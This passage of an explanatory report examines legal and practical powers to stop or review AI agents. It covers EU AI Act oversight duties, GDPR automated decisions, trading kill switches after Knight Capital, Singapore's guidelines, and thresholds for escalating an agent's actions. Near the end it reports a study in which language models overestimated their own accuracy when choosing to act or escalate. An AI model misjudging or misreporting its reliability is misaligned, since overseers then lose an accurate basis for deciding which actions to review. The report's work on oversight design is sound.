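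The article's last paragraph concerns remote biometric identification, such as software that matches a face in camera footage to a name. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Unlike the five abilities, this rule requires human approval before any action is taken. Because the checks must be separate, a second person who simply countersigns the first person's conclusion would not meet the requirement.

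The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. In these areas a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception may remove the double check where people need it most. But a border post with one officer on duty at night could not use the system if two people had to confirm each match.

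Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the Act's approach to oversight appears poorly suited to systems meant to operate largely without people. Their conclusion seems right for a loan agent that takes hundreds of steps per application, because nobody can understand and interpret each one. It applies less to the power to stop the system, which works the same way however many steps the agent takes.

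### What Article 26 requires of the deployer

A stop button needs someone able to use it, so the European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer of a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a bank clerk understands the agent but only the head of compliance, who lacks the training, may halt it, neither qualifies until the bank gives the clerk that authority or trains the head of compliance.

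The article lets the deployer organise its own resources. It sets no maximum number of cases per reviewer and no minimum time per case, and it does not specify whether anyone must be on duty while an agent runs overnight. A regulator could argue that "necessary support" includes enough time to think, and that 15 seconds per case is not enough. That seems a fair reading, though the text is not explicit on this point.

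Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If a deployer has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. It must also suspend use, which goes beyond being able to intervene. The duty covers the system as a whole, so an isolated mistake that the bank corrects would probably not trigger it, but a pattern of wrongful refusals to one group of applicants would.

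A financial institution fulfils the monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules of EU financial services law. The article contains no similar provision for the duty to assign competent people.

Article 26 also requires police to get authorisation from a judge, or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding, when they use biometric identification on recorded footage to search for a particular suspect. They must request it in advance or within 48 hours, but don't need it for the initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts linked to the offence. If the authority refuses, they must stop the search at once and delete the personal data linked to it. A refusal may come too late to prevent officers from questioning someone. To limit the harm, the article also forbids police to take a decision with adverse legal effects on a person based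 solely on the system's output.

### Dates, guidelines and standards

Most of these duties do not apply yet because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation amending the AI Act, postponed them. It cites late technical standards and member states' delays in setting up their authorities. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, lawmakers signed it on 8 July 2026 and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline for many high-risk systems.

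| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most prohibitions, and the general duty on AI literacy |
| 2 August 2026 | National authorities' powers against AI systems that present a risk |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 14 and 26 for systems in the Annex III areas, such as credit and hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Articles 14 and 26 for systems that are high-risk under product safety law |
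| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities |

Outside the public sector, a high-risk system already in use when the duties begin is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. If the invented bank started its loan agent in November 2027 and never changed it, Article 14 would never apply to it. An agent is unlikely to stay exempt for long, though, since firms tend to replace the underlying model every few months. It is unsettled whether a new model counts as a significant design change, but it probably does if the agent then behaves differently.

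For some regulated products, the Commission may also limit Article 14 where sector law gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to adopt rules specifying which products and requirements are affected. A hospital that buys a medical device containing an AI agent may therefore have to look for its oversight duties in medical device law.

The literacy duty covers all AI systems, so it is one of the few provisions that already apply to the payments agent. The amendment softened the duty, so providers and deployers now have to take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who deal with these systems, but do not have to guarantee any particular level. Under the Act, the bank must therefore do something to train the reviewer of supplier payments.

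Guidance is at an early stage. The Commission's draft of May 2026 explains which systems are high-risk and leaves the content of human oversight to later guidelines. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a consultancy's summary, lists human involvement and agentic systems among the topics the draft covers. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high risk guidelines*, a newsletter, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The amended Act also requires guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, but that provision sets no deadline. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has already issued a *Human oversight guideline*, which covers Article 14 as lawmakers adopted it in 2024.

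Technical standards will probably matter more to engineers than guidelines. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, a technical specification the Commission has accepted for this purpose, its system is presumed to comply. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a standard that covers human oversight, logging and transparency. If the standard sets a time within which a stop must take effect, most providers will build to that figure, but many will do no more than document a procedure if that is all it requires.

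### When a human decision still counts as automated

Article 22 of the GDPR gives individuals the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU Court of Justice treats this as a general prohibition, so it applies even if the individual never objects. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If a firm relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

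Those safeguards apply after the decision, and only for people who ask. A bank that meets an exception can therefore let its loan agent refuse applicants without prior approval. Otherwise, a person must make each decision. These rules mostly don't affect the payments agent, because the GDPR protects individuals and the furniture supplier is a company.

Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, a decision still counts as "solely" automated if an employee merely clicks "approve" at the end of the process. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

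The Court went further in December 2023 in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked the agency how it had calculated it. SCHUFA gave only a general outline and withheld the rest as a trade secret. It also argued that it just supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

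The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges worried that counting only the lender's final step as a decision would leave a gap in protection. The applicant could question the lender, which did not know how the score was calculated, but the agency that calculated it would have no duty to explain.

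The ruling concerns only a score from an outside agency, and the Court didn't say how strong the reliance on it must be or how long an employee has to spend on a file. Still, the same reasoning seems to apply when the invented bank's own agent recommends a refusal and a loan officer confirms it. The test is how far the recommendation determines the result, even if an officer signs the decision.

Approval rates are relevant evidence but can mislead. Suppose the loan agent recommends 1,000 refusals and the officers confirm 990. The officers may be confirming refusals without reading them, or the agent may have been right 990 times and the officers may have caught all ten mistakes. A court would want to know what the officers saw, how long they took, and whether they could have decided otherwise without having to justify it to a manager. A bank that relies on its officers to stay outside Article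 22 should therefore record how they review cases as well as what they decide.

If applications to a bank double and the number of officers stays the same, each officer has half the time per file and may start to confirm whatever the agent recommends. At some point the decisions become automated in the legal sense, even though nobody has changed the agent or the procedure. The bank would then be breaking the law unless an exception applies.

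Article 22 has not yet changed, and the 2026 amendment to the AI Act does not amend it. The Commission proposed separate changes to the GDPR in November 2025, but White & Case reported after the AI Act amendment took effect that these were still under negotiation. The proposal would turn Article 22 into a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. It would also clarify that a firm can rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. If lawmakers adopt it, fewer banks will need a loan officer to confirm the agent's decisions.

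### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new rules that have applied since February 2026. Under these rules, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can specify in regulations what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement.

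Firms have to rely on the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), for detail. Under its guidance on AI and data protection, written for the old Article 22, reviewers should actively check a system's recommendation rather than apply it routinely. They need the authority and competence to go against it, and should weigh other relevant factors. The ICO has had this guidance under review since the 2025 Act passed, but its basic idea fits the new wording well. The guidance is also close to the 2018 European guidelines, so a review that counts as meaningful in the UK would probably also count in the EU. UK courts don't have to follow the SCHUFA ruling, though they may take it into account.

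A decision that fails the test is unlawful in the EU unless an exception applies, but in the UK it is generally lawful as long as the firm provides safeguards. The firm must tell the person about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if they want it. The UK limits are tighter where the decision relies on sensitive data such as health records.

A UK lender therefore has less reason to pretend that a person decided. It can let the agent run and have its officers review only the cases where applicants object, which could give those applicants a much better review than if officers had to rush through every file. But many people who are wrongly refused will never object. They may not suspect an error, or they may apply to another bank, and review on request won't correct those refusals.

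### The authorities' own veto

Public authorities can also stop an AI system, even if the firm using it disagrees. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, each EU country has at least one market surveillance authority that enforces the AI Act. For high-risk systems that banks use in their financial services, that authority is normally the financial supervisor.

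Under *Article 79* of the EU AI Act, a national authority evaluates whether a system complies with the Act if it has sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system does not comply, the authority orders the company responsible to correct it, withdraw it from the market or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company fails to act, the authority can ban or restrict the system in its own country and must notify the European Commission and the other member states.

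Other EU countries' authorities then have three months to object to the restriction, or 30 days if the system breaks one of the Act's outright prohibitions. If nobody objects, the restriction counts as justified, and those authorities must also restrict the system. If anyone objects, Article 81 requires the European Commission to consult those involved and decide whether to extend the restriction to the whole EU or make the national authority lift it.

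The ban applies during the three months allowed for objections, so that wait doesn't leave people exposed. The evaluation is likely to be slower, and Article 79 sets no deadline for it. Even the 15 working days are long for an agent, since the invented bank's agent would make 9,000 payments in that time at 600 a day. An authority's veto can keep a bad system off the market, but someone inside the firm has to deal with harm in the meantime.

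Authorities can issue some orders without this kind of failure. According to Springlex's *Article 82 Compliant AI systems which present a risk* (2024), a copy of the legal text, an authority can demand measures against a high-risk system that complies with every rule but is still dangerous. Under the European Commission's *Article 83*, the authority can also restrict or withdraw a system over formal defects, such as missing technical documentation, if the provider does not fix them in time.

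These powers seem fairly weak until the high-risk duties begin in December 2027. An authority can order a correction under Article 79 only if the system breaks a rule, and before that date a loan agent with no stop button does not breach Article 14. The authority would have to find a breach of a rule that already applies, such as the prohibition on harmful manipulation.

The Commission exercises its own veto through its AI Office. Since the amendment, the AI Office alone supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. A typical example is an agent that an AI company builds on its own model and sells. Exceptions apply to regulated products, law enforcement, the justice system and some systems that financial institutions provide. The AI Office can inspect premises, order corrective measures and impose fines. It can also add penalty payments of up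 to 5 percent of a company's average daily income or turnover for each day the company fails to comply.

If the invented bank buys such an agent for its loans, the AI Office supervises the AI company and the national authority supervises the bank. A national authority that suspects the AI company of an infringement can ask the AI Office to look into it, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that this split could make it harder to intervene in time. The national authority could presumably still act against the bank as a deployer, but other banks would keep using the same agent.

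The Commission can also act against the model itself. Under Article 93 of the Act, it can request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a provider that refuses. This could stop every agent that runs on the model at once, including harmless ones. Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026 suggests how widespread the effects could be.

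The AI Act's powers have hardly had time to produce results. Article 79 has applied only since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*. Even a ban notified the next day would be open to objections for three months, until early November. By early October, only a national ban based on a prohibited practice, which has a shorter objection period, could have passed that stage.

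Data protection authorities have had longer to act under the GDPR, which lets them limit or ban the processing of personal data. On 30 March 2023, Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy through ChatGPT. OpenAI blocked access from the country and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and a way for users to object to the use of their data for training.

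## Rules on stopping automated systems in finance, health care and transport

Some sectors have more specific rules for automated systems than the AI Act. The rules for stopping automated stock trading are especially detailed, because trading software sends orders far faster than anyone could approve them. Under these rules, software makes most of the decisions to refuse an order, and people have the power to shut the software down. In health insurance, by contrast, California and some other US states allow only a clinician to make certain decisions to refuse coverage. California has also used its permit system to take a whole fleet of driverless cars off the road.

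### Automatic limits in US share trading

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. It covers brokers and dealers, which trade securities for customers or for themselves, if they have direct access to a trading venue. In the Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires these firms to have controls "reasonably designed" to reject an order that would take the firm or a customer past a credit or capital limit the firm set in advance. The controls must also reject orders with an inappropriate price or size, and orders that look like duplicates.

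This veto is a fixed rule applied before an order reaches the market. The 2011 text doesn't require anyone to approve individual orders, and it doesn't mention a stop button. Surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of executed trades, but these come too late to stop the trades.

The broker must keep the financial limits under its direct and exclusive control, even when a customer's software sends the orders. Otherwise a customer could raise its own limit. The broker must also review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify annually that they comply.

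The limit on totals would help the invented bank, whose €50,000 ceiling applies only to single payments. Suppose its 600 daily payments normally add up to €1.2 million. A daily ceiling of €2 million would stop an agent that had started paying every invoice twice, even if each invoice was small, but it would miss the €18,400 furniture fraud because that hardly changes the total.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

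Knight Capital Americas, a broker-dealer, handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the firm lost over $460 million after its software traded out of control for 45 minutes. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

The fault was in a router, a program that splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to trading venues. The router still contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had used a counter to detect when a customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

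In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the router's servers to prepare for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers, so the old function remained there. Nobody checked the technician's work, and no written procedure required a check.

At about 8:01 on 1 August, a Knight system began sending automatic emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of employees received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them when they arrived.

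When trading began, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received, because Power Peg no longer had a counter to stop it. The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It also had net short positions of about $3.15 billion in another 74, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back. Knight eventually lost roughly $10 million for each minute the router ran.

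In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by over 10 percent. As a result, some other investors got a worse price than they would otherwise have had, and some got a better one.

The router's speed explains the size of the loss, but not why people took 45 minutes to stop the router. As soon as the market opened, senior staff noticed large positions building up in an account that included trades Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but no software enforced it.

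Knight's main monitoring tool relied entirely on people to watch it. It sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so staff had to remember them. In heavy trading, it also fell behind and gave inaccurate figures. The account collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

Knight also had no procedure for such an incident. It relied mainly on its technology team, which searched for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working. Further orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

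Staff could have disconnected the router without finding the cause, but someone had to decide to do it. The SEC found that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Without it, an employee would have had to decide whether to cut off a router that carried about 1 percent or more of US share trading, including valid orders. The SEC's order does not record whether anyone hesitated for this reason, though hesitation would be understandable.

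An automatic limit would have spared them the decision. Knight already had software that shut down certain strategies of one trading group when they passed their profit-and-loss limits. If Knight had connected the $2 million limit to the router in the same way, trading would probably have stopped very early. The unwanted positions eventually reached $6.65 billion, over 3,000 times the limit. But a limit that low might also halt customers' orders on an ordinary busy day, so Knight would have had to set it carefully.

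Knight had reviewed its controls when the market access rule took effect and concluded that they complied. The review largely listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not cover what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight could have considered this after an accident in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved but did not check more broadly whether its controls could stop erroneous orders.

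FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that oversees US brokers, describes a more useful review, which includes analysing whether a firm's limits would prevent erroneous orders in different scenarios. For the invented bank, this would mean giving the checking program a thousand duplicate invoices in a test environment and counting how many it pays.

The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the first enforcement action under the rule, less than 3 percent of what the firm had lost in the market. For a trading firm, the potential loss is probably a stronger reason to install limits than the penalty. This is less true of an insurer that wrongly refuses a claim, because most of the harm falls on the patient.

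### The EU's kill functionality

EU law combines automatic limits with a stop that people operate. Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms that use algorithms to trade to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues they are connected to. A firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order, which lets it cancel a faulty algorithm's orders without cancelling the others.

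*Kill functionality* (2017), from the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, describes this power as essential for managing risk and keeping markets orderly. But it is narrower than the name suggests, because cancelling unexecuted orders does not reverse completed trades or prevent an algorithm from sending new orders. At Knight, cancelling orders would have achieved little unless someone had also shut down the router.

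The regulation separately requires a firm to have arrangements for switching off an algorithm without causing disorderly trading, and for managing the orders and positions that remain. The firm must review and test these arrangements every year. The invented bank faces a similar problem when it revokes its agent's credentials while payments are still waiting in the batch.

The regulation also specifies who must be available, and these requirements are more concrete than most duties in the AI Act. The trader in charge of an algorithm must monitor it in real time, and so must a risk control function that does not report to the trader and can challenge the trader's decisions. Compliance staff must always have direct access to the kill functionality or contact with someone who has it. Firms must periodically test how people with enough authority can reach each other outside trading hours.

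Monitoring systems must produce an alert within five seconds of the event. At Knight's rate, about 7,400 trades could have gone through in those five seconds, and a person would then have had to read the alert and respond.

For this reason, the regulation assigns the first response to software. Article 15 requires the software to block orders outside a set price range, orders of unusual value or volume, and excessive numbers of messages. It also requires a throttle that counts how often a trading strategy has run. After a set number of repeated executions, the system switches off until a designated employee turns it back on.

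The throttle seems the most useful of these rules for AI agents, because the system stays off until someone decides to resume. Staff don't have to notice a problem and agree on a shutdown while the damage grows. Suppose the invented bank's agent normally makes 75 payments an hour, and software disables it after 150. If the agent worked through a backlog at ten payments a second, the throttle would stop it after 15 seconds, whereas it could otherwise make 12,000 payments before staff reacted. A genuine backlog after a public holiday would also trigger the throttle, so someone would have to be there to restart the agent.

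People may also overrule an automatic block. Before a firm sends an order that its controls have blocked, the risk management function must verify it and a designated individual must authorise it. This is allowed only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The invented bank could use the same procedure for a genuine €60,000 invoice, which would be safer than raising the ceiling for every payment.

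A firm probably can't avoid the trading rules by having a person confirm each order. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026), trading can count as algorithmic if an algorithm determines any aspect of it beyond routing an order to a venue or processing it after the trade. The 2017 regulation exempts from its testing requirements only algorithms that make investment decisions and leave people to execute the orders by non-automated means. A trading firm therefore has less legal reason to add a nominal approval than a lender that wants to stay outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The trading firm can instead use human review where it helps.

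Despite detailed rules, national supervisors differed in how they oversaw pre-trade controls, governance, testing and outsourcing, which is partly why ESMA (2026) issued its briefing. The briefing also touches on the growing use of AI in trading.

### Singapore's guidelines for financial institutions

Outside trading, financial supervisors often write broader rules. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (2025) proposed guidelines on AI risk management that would cover all financial institutions and technologies including AI agents. It issued the final version on 7 October 2026 (The Business Times, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, 2026).

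The guidelines take effect in two phases, according to *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, a timeline from the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. The requirements on governance and risk management systems take effect on 7 October 2027, and those on controls over an AI system's life cycle on 7 October 2028. Human oversight is one of the life cycle controls, so institutions have two years to arrange it.

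MAS expects stronger controls where the risk is higher. According to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026), an institution must consider how much autonomy the AI has and what could happen if it performed poorly. A basic policy, such as a ban on entering client information, is enough for software that proofreads emails. AI used for credit decisions or insurance underwriting needs much closer scrutiny.

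Under this approach, a bank in Singapore would probably need fairly strong controls over a payments agent, because the agent moves money by itself. A test based on autonomy and consequences therefore covers some agents that a list of uses, like the one in the EU AI Act, misses. The drawback is that the bank assesses its own agent and may be tempted to give it a low rating.

The guidelines also call for an inventory of the institution's AI uses that names the people accountable for them. This modest requirement could save time in an emergency. If the payments agent went wrong at night, for example, whoever was on duty could look up whom to call.

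An institution remains accountable for AI that another company built or runs. If it can't reduce the risks to the level it has decided to accept, it should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service, The Business Times reports. This gives the institution a reason to veto an entire outside system. In practice, it can suspend a supplier's agent only if its staff or another system can take over the work, so it needs that alternative in place beforehand.

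A broad guideline can apply to both a chatbot and a payments agent, whereas a rule about cancelling orders suits only trading. But an inspector can check whether an alert arrived within five seconds more easily than judge whether human oversight is proportionate. For help with the details, firms can use a handbook with case studies, which a consortium of 24 banks, insurers, capital market firms and others developed and MAS published in March 2026. For decisions on single actions by agents, they can use SAFR, the non-binding white paper from July. MAS intends to consult the sector again in 2027 on what further guidance on agents would be useful.

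### Clinicians and refusals of treatment

Under California's SB 1120 and later laws in other US states, only a clinician may deny health insurance coverage for a treatment on the grounds that it is medically unnecessary. This resembles prior approval, since a denial that software proposes has no force until a clinician adopts it. However, the clinician is supposed to make the decision, not just confirm it.

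A rule about denials does not by itself prevent an insurer from letting software approve treatments. This one-sided rule makes sense if the aim is to protect patients from wrongful refusals, because a mistaken approval mostly costs the insurer money. At the invented bank, the dangerous mistake is a wrongful payment, so its reviewers should concentrate on the payments the agent proposes.

Delay also has a different effect than at the bank. If software proposes refusing to cover an operation and no clinician responds, default denial would block the refusal, and the insurer would pay. An insurer would probably prefer to leave the request pending, but a patient who needs the operation this week may be no better off than after a refusal. A clinician's veto therefore protects patients only if the clinician must also decide by a deadline.

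Rules that specify who must decide don't ensure that the person decides carefully. A clinician who reads the patient's history may find a reason for the treatment that the software missed, but one who signs a refusal without opening the file adds only a credential, not medical judgment. Legislators can specify which records a clinician must consider, and an auditor can check whether the clinician opened them, but it is much harder to verify that the clinician thought about them.

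### California's suspension of Cruise

In October 2023, California suspended the permits that allowed Cruise, a robotaxi company, to operate cars without a driver. A regulator can stop driverless cars this way without access to their software or controls, because the company has to take them off the road when its permit is suspended.

A veto over the whole fleet is reasonable when all the cars run the same software, because if one car misjudges a situation, the others would probably misjudge it too. With human drivers, suspending the dangerous driver's licence is enough, because one person's fault is little evidence about how others drive. The case for a fleet-wide veto also applies to a bank that runs many copies of one agent. However, suspending a whole fleet also prevents all the journeys that would have been safe.

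A regulator's veto can't help anyone in immediate danger. If a car is about to hit a pedestrian, the car itself or someone at the company has to stop it. The regulator also needs to know what happened before it can judge the risk, and the company usually holds the recordings.

A permit gives the regulator a strong position after a suspension, because the company needs the regulator's agreement before its driverless cars can return to the road. The invented bank needs no permit for its payments agent, so no authority can stop the agent by suspending one.

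### Who can stop what, and when

| Rule or case | Who holds the veto | When it takes effect | What it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| US market access rule | The broker, through limits that software applies | Before an order reaches the market | Each order that breaches a limit |
| EU kill functionality | Staff at the trading firm | After an order is sent and before it is executed | Any or all unexecuted orders |
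| EU throttle on repeated executions | Software stops the system; a designated employee restarts it | After a set number of executions | The trading system |
| Singapore's guidelines on outside AI services | The financial institution | When it cannot reduce the risk to a level it accepts | The service |
| SB 1120 and similar state laws | A clinician | Before the insurer refuses treatment on medical grounds | One refusal |
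| Cruise suspension | The state of California | While the fleet is already in service | All of the company's driverless cars in the state |

The differences mostly follow from how many actions a system takes and how much harm each one can do. Each of Knight's 4 million trades hardly mattered by itself, and nobody could have read them all. Refusing a patient treatment can do serious harm even once, but a clinician can examine the refusal before it takes effect. A payments agent can make one costly fraudulent payment or repeat a fault across hundreds of small ones. The invented bank therefore needs automatic limits on the total and speed of payments, as well as a reviewer for suspicious ones.

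The bank should also decide who may restart the agent. Under the EU's throttle rule, a designated employee must do this, and when a permit is suspended, the regulator decides. Article 14 of the AI Act requires a way to stop a high-risk system but does not specify who may turn it back on. If the accounts clerk can restart the payments agent because suppliers are waiting, the compliance department's stop may not last long.

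## Deciding which actions need approval

Reviewers can examine only some of what an agent does, so a firm has to choose which actions to send them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on agents' permissions, cites a survey of 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. According to the survey, users of the commercial agents often had to either approve a burdensome number of requests by hand or leave the decision to a language model whose workings they could not inspect.

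### Forbid, allow or ask

The usual compromise is to sort actions into those the agent may never take, those it may always take, and those that need a person's approval. In Huang and Zhou's *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), software first blocks forbidden actions, as in Besanson's design. It then checks the list of allowed actions and sends anything on neither list to a person. If the invented bank's agent proposes to pay a deposit for goods that haven't arrived, and no rule covers deposits, a reviewer will see the request.

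When an agent is forbidden from doing a task, a person often does it instead. Dayos, an automation company in one of IMDA's case studies, uses an agent for internal IT requests. The agent completes about 60 percent of them without an engineer; these are simple requests such as password resets. For another 30 percent, such as a failed connection between two programs, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer has to sign off. The agent does not work on the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes. Dayos sorted the requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The last criterion is sensible, though firms could easily forget it, because requiring a review achieves little if nobody can do it properly. The case study doesn't report how many mistakes occurred in each group.

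Other guidance uses similar criteria. IMDA recommends approval for high-stakes, irreversible and atypical actions, and suggests that users may add their own limits. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also recommends that a person review any action that reaches outside the organisation or in which the system has low confidence. An opinion piece in The Business Times by an executive at the database company MongoDB, *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, adds the effect on customers as a criterion.

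These features work badly if each one can trigger approval on its own. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* would escalate an action if the agent's chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or it costs more than a set limit. IMDA counts payments as irreversible, so under this rule the invented bank would have to approve all 600 payments a day, including €12 for printer paper, even though it can withdraw each one within half an hour.

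A firm may also want to approve actions that are clearly part of the agent's job. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a user study, separates what a task authorises from what the user prefers. A user who asks for an airport ride has authorised the booking, but may still want to confirm it. In preparation for the study, a language model sorted 18 actions into those to allow and those to escalate. It did well on this very small set, escalating all seven actions that went beyond the task and three of the other 11.

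Huang and Zhou warn that coarse categories block safe actions, while fine ones are a burden to maintain. If the invented bank wrote a separate rule for each supplier, it would catch more oddities at first, but someone would have to update the rules whenever a supplier changed its prices.

### Weighing the cost of a review

Besides listing features, the bank has to decide how large or how unusual a payment must be before it needs approval. It can do this by comparing the cost of a review with the harm the review prevents.

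Let p be the chance that an action is harmful and L the loss if a harmful action goes ahead. Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. A reviewer who catches a fraction d of harmful actions reduces this to p × (1 − d) × L, so the review saves p × d × L.

The review also has costs. Let c be the cost of the reviewer's time and the delay. The reviewer may also wrongly refuse a sound action, with probability v, and the firm then loses the value B of that action. Since the action is sound with probability 1 − p, wrongful refusals cost (1 − p) × v × B on average. The bank should therefore escalate when

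p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × v × B.

Suppose the invented bank has a London branch that reviews large payments to recently changed accounts, with the following invented numbers. One payment in 500 is fraudulent (p = 0.2%) and each fraud costs £50,000, so the expected loss is £100 per payment. Each review costs £8 in time and delay. Reviewers also wrongly refuse 2 percent of sound payments, which are worth £100 each to the branch, and this brings the cost of a review to about £10. A review saves £60 on average if reviewers catch 60 percent of the frauds, but only £5, half its cost, if they catch 5 percent.

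With these numbers, review saves more than it costs only if the catch rate is above roughly 10 percent. A bank that doesn't know its reviewers' catch rate therefore can't tell whether review is worth the cost, even if it knows the exact amount at risk.

The rule compares review only with letting the payment through, but the branch could also forbid the agent from making such payments. Letting them all through loses an average of £100 per payment to fraud and gains just under £100 from the legitimate ones, so it is about as good as forbidding them. Review is about £50 per payment better than either option if its catch rate is 60 percent, but about £5 worse if its catch rate is 5 percent.

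*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a simpler threshold from just the cost of human labour and the cost of an error. In the notation above, the rule is to escalate when p is greater than c/L, which is correct if reviewers catch every error and never refuse a sound action. At the London branch, it would send a reviewer any payment with more than a 1 in 6,250 chance of fraud. Review is worth its cost only above about 1 in 3,000 if reviewers catch 60 percent of fraud, and only above 1 in 250 if they catch 5 percent.

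*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a paper on software that reads financial documents, accounts for errors that remain after review. It concludes that a single confidence threshold is generally not optimal for every field in a document, because errors differ in cost and reviewers catch some more easily than others. For an invoice, this would mean checking the account number more readily than the date.

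The decision should also depend on whether a reviewer can do anabout the risk. A reviewer can phone the supplier about a changed account number, but may have no way to tell whether a consultant really worked the 40 hours on an invoice. If both payments are equally risky, the bank should send the first to a reviewer and find another check for the second. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) tested a ranking of language model answers that considered both risk and whether a reviewer could correct the error. When reviewers could check 20 percent of the answers, this ranking nearly tied with a ranking by risk alone on one measure of the remaining errors and did better on another. The advantage depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which types of error a reviewer could correct.

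### Estimating the chance of harm

The bank could set p from the agent's stated confidence, but language models are often wrong about their own accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models cases that people had already decided, such as loan applications. Each model predicted the human decision and then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate. In some runs, it was also told how accurate a simple statistical prediction was for that kind of case. The researchers inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy by comparing how often the model escalated with and without this information.

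The models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66 percent. Some errors canceled out in the averages. GPT-5-mini's estimates averaged 80 percent, close to its actual accuracy of 78 percent, but it underestimated its accuracy by 38 points in one group of loan cases and overestimated it by 27 points in one group of Wikipedia comments.

The models also differed in how accurate a prediction had to be before they would act on it. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the stated accuracy was about 53 percent, while GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same family, reached that rate at 91 percent. If a bank leaves escalation to the agent's judgment and then switches models, its reviewers could suddenly receive far more or far fewer requests.

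Instructions helped when the model also had more time to reason. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a wrong action was four times as bad as an escalation and gave it more reasoning time, the share of cases in which it made the better choice by that measure rose from 64.7 to 87.1 percent. Further training brought another model, Qwen3.5-9B, to almost 100 percent, but this fell to about 84 percent without the statement of accuracy. It had learned to apply the rule to a probability it was given, which is easier than estimating one. Newer and larger models may estimate their own accuracy better. The loan cases tested only whether a model could predict the lender's decision, which may itself have been a mistake.

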